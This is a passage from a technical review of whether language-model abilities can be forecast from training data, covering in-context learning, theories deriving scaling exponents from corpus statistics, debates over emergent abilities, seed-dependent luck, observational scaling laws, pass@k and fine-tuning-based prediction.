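A forecast of induction heads does not cover everything that people call in-context learning. The early work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most users care about few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model does the next one.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this output to a model's computation can make it do the task without examples. In 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, disabling the function-vector heads severely reduced few-shot accuracy. In the models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads that were not also function-vector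 heads did little more harm than disabling random heads. Some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so copying might be a necessary first step.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing the reward for copying. They trained a model with a billion weights on the Pile, but ignored its errors on every token that it could have predicted by completing a repeated pair. These made up 31.7% of the training tokens. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. They then tested both models on tasks such as matching countries with capitals, giving them five examples of each task, none of which contained the correct answer. The model trained without the reward for copying scored 22.1% on average, and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. Both began to learn these tasks at about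 the same point in training.

This few-shot ability therefore does not depend on strong induction heads arriving suddenly, as they usually do, although the altered model still had a few weak ones. It may still depend on repetition in the data, because Şahin and colleagues left the repeated phrases in the text and the model could use them to predict other tokens. The text also still contained the parallel phrases that Chen and colleagues studied. Those phrases are probably a better guide to few-shot learning than exact repeats, but nobody has a formula for predicting from their number in a corpus when the ability will appear or how accurate it will be.

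## From corpus statistics to the speed of learning

Researchers have formulas for how quickly a model's average loss falls as it trains on more text, which is a broader question than few-shot learning. The speed depends on the scaling exponent, which developers normally find by training several models and fitting a curve to their losses. Two theories try to derive the exponent from the data instead. In the first, loss falls because a model trained on more text learns to use words from further back. In the second, it falls because the model picks up skills one by one, starting with the most useful. The second theory would be more helpful for predicting abilities, but the first has better evidence.

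### How more text extends the usable context

It is hard to guess which word follows "the". It gets easier after reading the whole sentence, and slightly easier again after reading the whole page. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, built a theory on this pattern. They describe it with the conditional entropy H(n), the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. As n grows, H(n) falls towards a floor H∞ roughly like this:

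H(n) − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If γ is 0.325, doubling the context removes about 20% of the uncertainty that remains above the floor.

The theory also depends on how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. Suppose that "dog" and "barked" each make up one token in a thousand. If they were unrelated, "barked" would come exactly five tokens after "dog" at one position in a million. In real text this happens more often, and the excess over one in a million is their correlation at distance five. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated these correlations for all of the roughly 67 million pairs in a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and summarised the resulting table at each distance by the strength of its strongest pattern. That strength falls with distance n roughly as n^(−β).

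The scaling exponent follows from these two quantities in four steps:

1. A model sees only a sample of D tokens, so chance makes some unrelated tokens look related. This noise shrinks as D^(−1/2), just as an opinion poll needs four times as many people to halve its error.
2. A correlation at distance n can help only if it stands out from the noise, which requires n^(−β) to be larger than D^(−1/2), apart from a constant.
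3. Solving for n gives the longest distance that the model can use, n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
4. A model that makes good use of the last n* tokens has a loss of about H(n*). Putting n* into the formula for H(n) gives L − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

The scaling exponent is therefore γ/(2β). Loss falls quickly if extra context is very informative (a large γ) or if correlations persist over long distances (a small β).

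The main assumption, made in the fourth step, is that a model soon learns to use everything within its reach, so only the reach limits its performance. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for distances of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining error fell faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count n-grams.

### How well the prediction works

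The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by OpenAI models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on larger and larger portions of each and measured how the loss fell.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.325/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185 | 0.265/(2 × 0.94) ≈ 0.141 |
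| Prediction with its margin of error | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, five smallest amounts of data | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, all amounts of data in the fit | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The agreement is good, especially since the researchers did not adjust anything to fit the learning curves. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts down to the edge of the predicted range as the fit includes more data. The researchers expected the formula to break down once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length, and this drift may be the start of that breakdown.

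Given these two exponents, halving the loss above the floor would take roughly 40 times as much text for TinyStories and roughly 140 times as much for WikiText.

The researchers also tested each context length separately. A model's ability to use five tokens of context improves along a different curve from its ability to use fifty. In theory, the curves for different context lengths n should coincide after dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ. They nearly did, and the match got visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its measured range. The exception was a model built like Meta's LLaMA, whose curves on TinyStories lined up best with a β of about 0.65 instead of 0.88. Nobody has explained why, but the model's overall loss still agreed with the prediction.

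This is almost a forecast from the corpus alone. Anyone can compute β by counting, but counting does not work for γ because there are more than 10¹⁹ possible sequences of even five tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore trained models on as much of each corpus as they could and used the models' losses to estimate H(n). Models of several designs gave similar values, so γ seems to be a property of the text. But a developer who has already trained a good model on a corpus has less need for a forecast. Estimates that need less computation may be possible. The researchers cite an earlier value of 0.23, which came from compressing text that was mostly news articles.

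The test also covers only short distances. The usable context never exceeded a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText, correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the estimate of γ for that corpus is based on only three points. Extrapolating either number to the length of a book would be risky.

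### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of distances. They suppose that everything a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. One quantum might be a fact and another a procedure such as adding two numbers. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If we rank the quanta from most to least useful, the theory says that the share of predictions that the k-th one helps with is

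p(k) ∝ k^(−(1+α))

Here α describes how unequal the skills are and is not itself the scaling exponent for data. Suppose that a model needs τ examples to learn any skill. In a corpus of D tokens, the k-th skill comes up about D · p(k) times. The last skill the model learns, with rank n, is the one that comes up exactly τ times, so

D · n^(−(1+α)) ∝ τ, and therefore n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

If α is 0.5, then n grows as D^(2/3), so a model trained on ten times the data learns roughly 4.6 times as many skills. For example, if each skill takes 100 examples to learn, a model would learn roughly 245 skills from a million tokens and roughly 1,136 from ten million.

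The loss above the floor comes from the skills the model still lacks. The sum of p(k) over all ranks beyond n is proportional to n^(−α), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). In the example, the missing skills would matter for 4.9% of predictions after a million tokens and 2.3% after ten million. The theory can explain why overall loss falls smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly, as addition seemed to in GPT-3.

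Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem. Each input named one of 500 tasks and gave a string of 100 zeros and ones. Each task had its own three positions in the string, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones there was odd or even. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law. The network learned each task fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average loss declined smoothly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) later reproduced this kind of learning using equations with only one fitted constant.

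That experiment shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the data. To look for both in language, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, which lists how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same internal parts to predict them. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law. The theory predicted a slope of −1.08 from the losses of the Pythia models, and the measured slope was −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but would also fit many other theories.

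*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why skills follow a power law. It models all possible inputs as points on a grid, with random links between neighbours that call for the same behaviour. With few links, the points form small clusters, and with many, nearly all of them join a single giant cluster. At the threshold between the two, cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts like one of Michaud's quanta. For data with many dimensions, this gives an α of 1. Brill tested the idea only on artificial data.

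### Rare skills may not take proportionally longer

The quantization model implies that a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much training to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two of the odd-or-even tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. The network began to improve quickly on it just after mastering the common one, a pattern the researchers compare to falling dominoes.

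The cause is the optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The simplest optimizer makes changes in proportion to the errors, so a rare task moves the weights very little. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the changes. While the network is still bad at the common task, that task largely determines which way the weights move. Once the network has learned the common task, Adam takes much larger steps on the rare one than its frequency would suggest.

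In the extreme case, every skill takes equally long to learn, regardless of frequency. Ten times as much training would then bring ten times as many skills, rather than the 4.6 times the original theory predicts. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 tasks, the best settings of Adam gave results between the two predictions. With α at 0.5, the thousandth skill needs 32 times as much training as the hundredth under the original theory, but only ten times as much if skills are learned one after another, each taking equally long. A forecast based on frequencies could therefore get the order of the skills right but their timing wrong.

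### Combining skills

Many abilities require several skills at once, and most combinations of skills never occur in any corpus. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four. Even if every token in a ten-trillion-token corpus belonged to a different combination, the corpus would cover less than 3% of them. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, compare this shortage of examples to the poverty of the stimulus. A model that can handle even a tenth of the combinations must have learned to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

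Arora and Goyal treat each piece of text as the product of a small random set of skills, all of which a reader needs in order to understand it. They test understanding with multiple-choice questions. In one classic example, city councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the question is who feared violence. A model that can't tell gives each group a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69 nats, while a person, who answers without hesitation, would have none. Arora and Goyal argue that such mistakes must become rarer as a model's loss approaches the floor.

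Suppose a model misunderstands 5% of all pieces of text. Because the skills are mixed at random, these failures cannot be concentrated in a large share of the skills, so for most skills the model must understand nearly every piece that requires them. Almost the same is true for most pairs and triples of skills. Models therefore improve at combinations of skills nearly as fast as at single skills.

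The main objection is that real text does not mix skills at random. Legal reasoning often appears with formal prose and hardly ever with knitting patterns. A model could fail at most unusual combinations without much effect on its average loss, because so little text requires them. A forecast would be most useful for these combinations, since nobody has examples to count.

The theory also assumes that mistakes on the questions closely track the loss above the floor. This assumption may be unreliable, because the models that Cheng and colleagues trained first on logic or on brackets had the same perplexity but differed by seven points on language tasks. Arora and Goyal also take the scaling law as given. Low loss on new text already means that a model has generalised, so their theory works out what follows from generalisation but does not explain it. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic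 Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) adds a description of the learning process to the same framework, and *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) extends similar ideas to explain why progress sometimes stalls.

### Power laws from data that have none

Both the theory about context and the quantization model trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found a power law in the loss even when the data had none. Their data were random walks on a network of 8,192 points, joined at random by about 53,000 links. Each step follows a randomly chosen link from the current point, and the model has to predict the next point. All the points have similar numbers of links, so none appears much more often than the rest, and the correlation between points fades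 exponentially with distance. The loss of small transformers still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. A power law fitted the results far better than an exponential curve did.

This is hard to explain with the quantization model. The roads appear about equally often in the training data, so if each is a separate thing to learn, the network should learn them all at about the same time and the loss should drop suddenly. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that skills have power-law frequencies.

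This is less of a problem for the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. The next town depends only on the current one, so a longer context does not help, and all the improvement comes from learning to use a single token well. The theory assumes that this kind of learning is fast, and learning with an exponent of 0.75 is much faster than with 0.14 or 0.19. In ordinary text, the slow growth of the usable context could still be what limits a model.

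Barkeshli and colleagues also found that an exponent can look less than half its true size when researchers ignore the floor, the loss that no model could get below. Suppose that ten times the data lowers the loss from 4 to 3, and that the floor is 2. The total loss has fallen by a quarter, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.12, but the part above the floor has halved, which corresponds to 0.30. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to their losses on logarithmic axes without subtracting a floor, both to estimate γ and to measure the learning curves. The two sides of their comparison may therefore agree partly because they share the same distortion. Michaud and colleagues also ignored the floor. Correcting this nearly doubles their exponent for the Pythia models and moves the predicted slope to about −1.16, which happens to be closer to the measured −1.24.

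Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that the text hardly affects the exponent. They attribute the exponent to softmax, which converts a model's final numbers into probabilities. When the right prediction is a confident one, softmax makes the corrections to the weights shrink as the model improves, which slows learning in the same way for almost any data. The resulting exponent is one third, and their fits to four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. They accept that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training and suggest that learning follows a steeper law later.

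On this view, the data mainly change the constant A in the scaling law, which moves the whole curve up or down, so a forecaster would need to predict A from the corpus. Liu and Gore say it is still unclear how the data determine A. The size of the exponent cannot settle the dispute, because the quantization model also gives an exponent of exactly one third when α is 0.5.

### From average loss to particular abilities

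Even a perfect forecast of the average loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. A corpus of chemistry papers and a corpus of court judgments could have the same γ and β, and models trained on them would then improve at the same speed while learning different things. According to the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, a model should need data proportional to n^(2β) before it can begin to learn a task that depends on connecting words n tokens apart. But tasks of every kind can involve the same distances, so the formula cannot distinguish between them, and nobody has tested it on a task.

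The quantization model looks more promising because it is about skills. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and helps once in every billion tokens, it should appear after about a trillion tokens. But a forecaster would rarely know either number, and working out how often a skill helps is as hard as counting the documents that show how to calculate a slope.

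The quanta also probably don't correspond to abilities a person would think of. One of the groups that Michaud and colleagues found was recognisably a skill, continuing a sequence of numbers, but most groups consisted of correct predictions of a single token, usually in similar circumstances. Someone might be able to describe such a group after seeing it, but would be unlikely to think of testing for it beforehand. The method also finds only what a trained model can already do.

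Most tokens in ordinary text also depend on more than one quantum. When the researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a typical token improved at several sizes, which in their theory means that several quanta help predict it. They acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual, with no indivisible units, and say that assuming such units exist is probably their riskiest assumption. If quanta do exist, an ability that needs only a few of similar rank would appear suddenly, while one that needs many of different ranks would improve slowly. Identifying an author from 125 words of text probably requires many quanta, covering everything from spelling habits to favourite subjects, so on this theory it should improve gradually.

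## Whether the order and timing of new abilities can be foretold

Forecasters have some warning when an ability improves gradually. If successive models answer 5%, 10% and 20% of the questions on a test correctly, a forecaster can extend the curve. But if the scores are 0%, 0% and then 80%, there is no trend to extend until the ability has already appeared. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often abilities appear this suddenly.

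### Are the jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design, later beat guessing with 540 billion.

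Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many apparent jumps in ability to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. A per-token accuracy of 0.5 then gives a score of 0.1%, 0.8 gives 11%, and 0.95 gives 60%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. Small tests can hide early progress entirely, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will get nothing right on 100 questions about 90% of the time.

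The arithmetic scores of GPT-3 and related models fell with the length of the answer in roughly this way, although the tokens in a real answer are not independent. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found signs of emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring methods.

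Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple choice is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets credit only if it ranks the right option first. The jumps disappeared when they rescored LaMDA, another Google model, with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

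A model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score improved before the training loss reached 2.2, where accuracy on MMLU began to rise. But until then the score was no better than 0.75, and the probability of the correct option stayed flat. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from lower confidence rather than from learning answers.

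The same threshold applied to a set of Chinese examinations and to school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, while performance on eight other tests improved from the start. Some abilities therefore seem to begin at a definite point, even on a continuous measure. However, the figure of 2.2 is of little use to other developers, because losses from different corpora or tokenizers are not comparable, and a developer can find the threshold only by training a model that passes it.

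Where the argument about scoring applies, forecasters can track the gradual improvement and work out when whole answers will start to come out right. The all-or-nothing score is still often the one that matters for safety, since a computer attack that gets nine steps out of ten right usually fails.

### A common order

The order in which abilities appear may be predictable even if their timing is not. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether different models acquire abilities in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They ran all 91 on about 20 checkpoints of each model. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion weights and came from four families trained on different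 mixtures of text. In the main analysis, they counted an ability as having emerged once a model reached 80% accuracy on the task.

Nearly all the models learned copying first. Changing between capital and small letters came next, then word forms, then translation, and harder reasoning and many of the combined tasks came last. The researchers compared the orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged .81 over 45 pairs of models, with a low of .64. In nine of these pairs, both models come from the same family and share their training data, but the average for the other 36 is also .81. Even Crystal, trained largely on code, and Amber, trained mostly on ordinary text, had a correlation of .87.

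This result is less helpful than it looks to someone who has only a corpus. If quite different mixtures of text lead to nearly the same order, the differences between them explain little of that order, and the best guide to the next model's order is the order in earlier models. Much of the agreement may also reflect how hard the tasks are, since few people would expect a model to master three-step arithmetic before copying. Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last in its ranking, which raises the correlation between models that fail at the same hard tasks.

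The agreement also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When the researchers defined the emergence point as half of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to .53, and for one pair it was only .09. A weak model that never gets more than 10% of the answers right reaches half its best at 5%, which is little evidence of whether it can do the task. The fixed threshold is more sensible for most purposes, but it shows the order in which models become competent at tasks rather than the order in which they begin to improve.

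In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, all of which involved giving the first letter of a word. A developer who sees that a model can do both parts therefore has some reason to expect the combination, but a missing part does not rule it out.

Liu and colleagues also predicted full learning curves for held-out combined tasks. For each task, they recorded the model's activations just before it began its answer and averaged them over many prompts. They estimated a held-out task's accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracy of other tasks at that checkpoint, giving more weight to tasks with similar average activations. Across models, the average R² between the predicted and actual curves ranged from .68 to .84.

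This R² is a squared correlation, so it measures whether two curves have the same shape and ignores any constant gap between them, which can be large. When the researchers predicted combined tasks from simple ones alone, R² for the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 rose slightly, from .84 to .86, but the average error grew from 10 percentage points to 24. They also left out tasks whose curves were almost flat, mostly those involving spelling a word backwards, which the models hardly ever managed.

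The method uses a model's internal representations rather than its training data. It uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task. To predict a task's score at a checkpoint, it also needs the other tasks' scores at that checkpoint. The result is good evidence that tasks with similar internal representations develop together. A developer could use the method to reconstruct how an ability grew, but not to predict before training whether one will appear.

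### The same data, different luck

Most studies of emergence include only one training run of each model. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In one experiment, they taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly could not.

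This can make a smooth trend look like a jump. Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Score of the most common kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Medium | 35% | 38% | 10% |
| Large | 65% | 62% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 82% | 90% |

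The average rises gradually, but a developer who trains one model of each size never sees it. They would most likely see a jump from 10% to 90% between the medium and large models. Another developer with the same data might see the jump one size earlier or later. About one in eight developers would see the medium model succeed and the large one fail.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition experiment, where the share of successful runs grew gradually while the most common score jumped. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring method did not create it. There was also a real minimum size, since models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a single run at each size would have overestimated it.

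Their other experiments varied the training data as well as the size of the model, which makes them more relevant to forecasting from a corpus. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, replaced some of its last weights with random ones, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every run scored close to zero because the model did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above chance. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above chance. A model three times the size did so in every run with only 10%.

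They also returned to English questions, testing whether models learn to move the first auxiliary or the main one (the hierarchical rule). They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial English in which every question fitted both rules, and they set the exact proportions of other sentences that indirectly favoured each rule. When 10% of these other sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs scored 0% on questions that distinguish the two rules and others scored 80–100%. Raising that share made runs more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but even at 100% some runs still learned the other rule.

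In both experiments, the composition of the data changed the odds of success but did not determine the result of any one run. The average training loss would not have identified the successful runs either, because its distribution across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, with no gap between the runs that had learned the ability and those that had not. It is uncertain whether models of commercial size split in the same way, since nobody has trained 80 of them and randomising the last part of a finished model is only a rough substitute.

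### Why luck matters more for some abilities

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* attributes chance differences in whether and when models learn an ability to attention. It tested ten versions of each of five Pythia models, which had between 14 and 410 million weights. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. The larger models learned to do so sooner on average, but versions of the same model learned at very different times.

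The researchers then copied the attention weights from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Doing this for 16 attention heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model evidently had most of what it needed but attended to the wrong tokens.

The researchers used artificial data to study what makes the right tokens hard to find. In one task, similar to the odd-or-even problem of Michaud and colleagues, each output bit depended on a few particular input bits. Small transformers could learn this for 8-bit inputs, whichever bits mattered. With 32-bit inputs, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output bit depended on only one input bit or on all of them. In a second task, a model always had to look at three neighbouring cells in an earlier row. Models learned this easily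 with short rows but made no progress with rows of 512 cells. When the researchers steered attention towards the right cells, the models learned almost immediately.

More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is a separate chance to learn the pattern. If each head independently had a 5% chance of learning it in a given time, the chance that at least one would learn it is 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. This would help explain why larger models succeed more often and sooner. Real heads are unlikely to be fully independent, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

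These results suggest examining how many earlier tokens a prediction depends on in a corpus, and how much other text surrounds them. An ability that requires finding a few relevant words in a long document should be harder to learn, and its timing more variable, than one that depends on the previous word. But the researchers knew where a model should look because they had designed the tasks. Ordinary text has no single correct set of words to attend to, so no one can yet measure these properties directly. The relevant positions were also fixed in the artificial tasks, whereas an induction head has to search for matching content, and models may learn to do that differently.

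### Forecasts as probabilities

A forecast made before training should therefore give the probability that a training run will produce the ability, such as a 35% chance that a model of a certain size, trained on a certain corpus for a trillion tokens, will answer at least half of a set of sums correctly. A forecast of timing should likewise give a range of points at which the ability might emerge. One training run cannot show whether 35% was right, but many forecasts can be checked together. If a forecaster gives 35% to each of 100 abilities, about 35 of them should appear.

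Developers should interpret trial runs in the same way. If an ability appears in 30% of runs, three trial runs will all lack it about a third of the time. A dangerous ability that fails to appear in one small test model may still appear in the next model trained on the same data.

Once a training run has begun, measurements inside the model can narrow the range of times when an ability might appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* trained 30 small models with different seeds, and they learned to copy repeated sequences after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues would give all 30 the same time. The attention component that looks at the preceding token formed about 975 steps before copying did. The paper used 15 of the models to set the margins, then predicted an interval of about 300 steps for each of the other 15. All 15 learned to copy within their predicted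 intervals. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only about 50 steps of notice.

This kind of warning can be false if the component has another use. In an artificial language where looking at the preceding token was useful in itself, the component formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, so the rule raised ten false alarms. There were none when the rule also required an early sign of copying.

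*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fitted a constant to five Pythia models and used it to predict when induction would appear in six others. All six predictions were accurate to within 25%, with a typical error of 5%. But five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated corpus, and the five Pythia models examined in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* all began copying after about the same number of tokens, so the test is weaker than it seems. OLMo-1B is better evidence because it gave almost the same constant despite having a different design and corpus.

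### Forecasting from other models' scores

Another approach does not use the corpus. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. The scores were so closely correlated that three weighted combinations of them captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first combination, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone.

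To predict a new ability, the researchers used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating these three numbers to performance on the target task, then applied the curve to stronger models. The method predicted performance well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from the amount of training computation were much less accurate, because some model families gain more ability than others from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas before testing them on 20 later models, including the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and the formulas predicted those models' performance well.

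The training data affects these forecasts only through the test scores. If a developer adds more code to the corpus, the model will probably do better on programming tests, and the forecast will rise for tasks that depend on programming, whether or not the forecaster knows why. But someone has to train and test a model before the method can take its data into account, so the method cannot help a developer choose between two corpora that no model has been trained on.

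Smooth curves across many models do not rule out luck in individual runs. Each of the 77 models was a single run, and a curve fitted to all of them is something like an average. If runs fall into two groups on some ability, the curve could be accurate on average but badly wrong about the next model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to evidence that training on test-like tasks can also make performance look more predictable than it is, and can make the effects of scale hard to separate from those of a model's age.

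The method needs at least a few weaker models that do slightly better than chance. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) got around this by making tests easier. For example, they gave models part of a worked solution and measured how accuracy rose as they revealed more. Small models that scored near zero without help then got some answers right. The researchers fitted a single curve relating accuracy to model size and amount of help, and used it to predict how larger models would do with no help.

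In one series of models, researchers predicted the largest model's score on school mathematics problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. They used help from a stronger model, which could see the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The largest model scored 25.9%. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests they studied, the typical error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

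For a developer who has a test and some smaller models, these methods are currently more useful than anything calculated from the corpus. But they require the test, and the versions that reveal part of a solution also require worked solutions. Nobody had a test for naming the author of an online comment when OpenAI trained GPT-4-base, so there would have been no curve to fit.

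## Abilities that are present before they can be seen

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. An ability is latent if ordinary prompting does not show it but many attempts or light training do.

Latent abilities make forecasts hard to score. Suppose someone predicts from a corpus that a model will be able to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle, and the model fails. The forecast counts as wrong, even if a month later another tester finds a prompt that works. A prediction that the model will lack the ability looks right until someone finds a way to elicit it. A forecast therefore has to specify the test as well as the ability, including the number of attempts and whether the tester may fine-tune the model.

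### What many attempts reveal

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who makes only one attempt will almost certainly see it fail, and it takes 459 attempts to have a 99% chance of seeing a success.

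In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one attempt in ten succeeds, half of all possible groups of five contain it, so pass@5 is 50%. Researchers then average the results over all the problems in a test.

You can't work out pass@k from the average score on single attempts alone. A model that solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time has the same average as one that always solves one problem and never the other 99. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the first model will solve about 63 and the second still only one.

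A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On questions with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. And someone with 100 different answers to a mathematics problem may not know which one is right. Rare successes matter more when they are easy to recognise, as in hacking, where an attacker can see whether the attack worked.

### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

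Light training can also reveal an ability, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to predict what stronger models would do. They tested OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, on MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions, and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. When the prompt contained only a few examples, the 3-billion-weight checkpoints did little or no better than guessing. The larger models passed the emergence point on all four tests before the end of their training.

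After fine-tuning on a task, weaker checkpoints began to succeed at it, and more fine-tuning data moved the emergence point to weaker checkpoints still. The researchers measured a checkpoint's strength by its pretraining loss L and described its accuracy as a flat line that bends upwards:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the accuracy before the ability appears, A is how steeply accuracy rises afterwards, and E is the loss at the bend. The bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

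E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants that the researchers fitted to the results of many fine-tuning runs. To predict when the ability would appear without any fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in the prompt.

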